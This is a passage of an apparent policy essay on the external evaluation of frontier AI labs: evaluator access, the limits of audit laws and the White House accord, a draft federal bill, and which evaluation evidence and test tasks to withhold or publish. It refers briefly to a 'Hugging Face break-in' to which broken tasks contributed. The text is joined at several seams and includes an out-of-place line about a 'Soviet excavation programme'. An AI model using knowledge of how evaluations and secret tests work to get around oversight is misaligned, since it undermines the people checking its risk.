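Access is also less useful to outside evaluators if employees are afraid to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told reporters they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, but whoever is right, other staff may now be more cautious.

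None of these evaluators can stop a project. The companies still decide whether to train or release a model, and neither has announced a stopping condition that an evaluator could enforce. Evaluators can, however, disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The Soviet excavation programme is not known to have faced this much scrutiny, but Anthropic still decides how to respond to the review.

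### Audit laws and the White House accord

The White House accord gives nobody outside the companies the power to stop a project. Its promises of monitoring and outside audits are voluntary, so a company that broke them would risk damage to its reputation but no legal penalty.

Illinois's audit law is stronger because a company cannot choose to skip the audit. But requiring an audit does not in itself let the auditor halt a training run. The auditor can report a problem, and a public official or court with the authority to stop the work then has to act on it. The same limit applies to California's auditor legislation, though rules about auditors can make their reports more trustworthy. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may prove a stronger check, because a company cannot overrule a judge as it can an evaluator.

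Congress could also override state laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz lists criticisms of the company by Nathan Calvin, who says a draft federal bill Anthropic shared with Congress would displace significant parts of state law. He thinks some of its wording was apparently meant to prevent states from blocking dangerous models, and that the bill also seems to make it extremely hard for the federal government to block them. This is a critic's reading of a leaked draft, and he says the bill had good provisions too, but it shows why a legal power to stop a project may be less secure than it looks.

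DSG's *Governance and Policy Resources*, from a non-profit concerned with SRM, describes a similar choice between binding law, which can prevent one country from acting alone but may take years or decades to build, and voluntary codes, which arrive sooner but lack enforcement. Because SRM needs special aircraft, governments have some of that time. AI developers are unlikely to wait that long, so legislators would do better to create a body with general authority to suspend a project than to write detailed rules for current models. AI Impacts suggests considering something like the boards that review medical experiments. Such a board could refuse permission, which embedded evaluators can't, though it might also block useful work.

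### What to publish and what to withhold

Even an evaluator with good access may be unable to show its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give rivals a "roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

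A reader cannot tell whether a missing passage would have helped a reckless rival or merely embarrassed Anthropic before it sold shares to the public, since both are plausible reasons for withholding it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* quotes a source as saying that what companies consider important trade secrets can overlap with what people need to know to judge a model's risk. METR reduced the problem by stating which kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. A second evaluator with the same access could reduce it further by checking whether the hidden evidence supported the published conclusions.

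Withholding test questions has a similar drawback. It keeps other developers from training on the questions, but outsiders then can't check whether they were too easy or had wrong answers. Broken tasks contributed to the Hugging Face break-in, and secrecy makes such mistakes harder to find.

Evaluators could publish their methods and results while keeping the tasks and scoring software private. To check a company's rating, outsiders mainly need to know how the test worked, how many attempts the model had, how well people did, and which result would have changed the rating. Rivals gain most from a large supply of tasks and the software that scores them. Old questions could be released after they are replaced, though biology questions might have to stay secret because attackers could learn from them too. Evaluators could also publish a digital fingerprint of the secret test in advance, a short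 code that would reveal any later change to the file.

Companies and evaluators should settle these terms before testing begins. In the bird flu dispute, the American advisory board asked for restrictions only after the two teams had written their papers, and it dropped that request within about three months. One difficulty was that nobody had a workable way to share the details only with the people who needed them. Embedded evaluators could solve that problem for AI if companies let more than one group see the full evidence.
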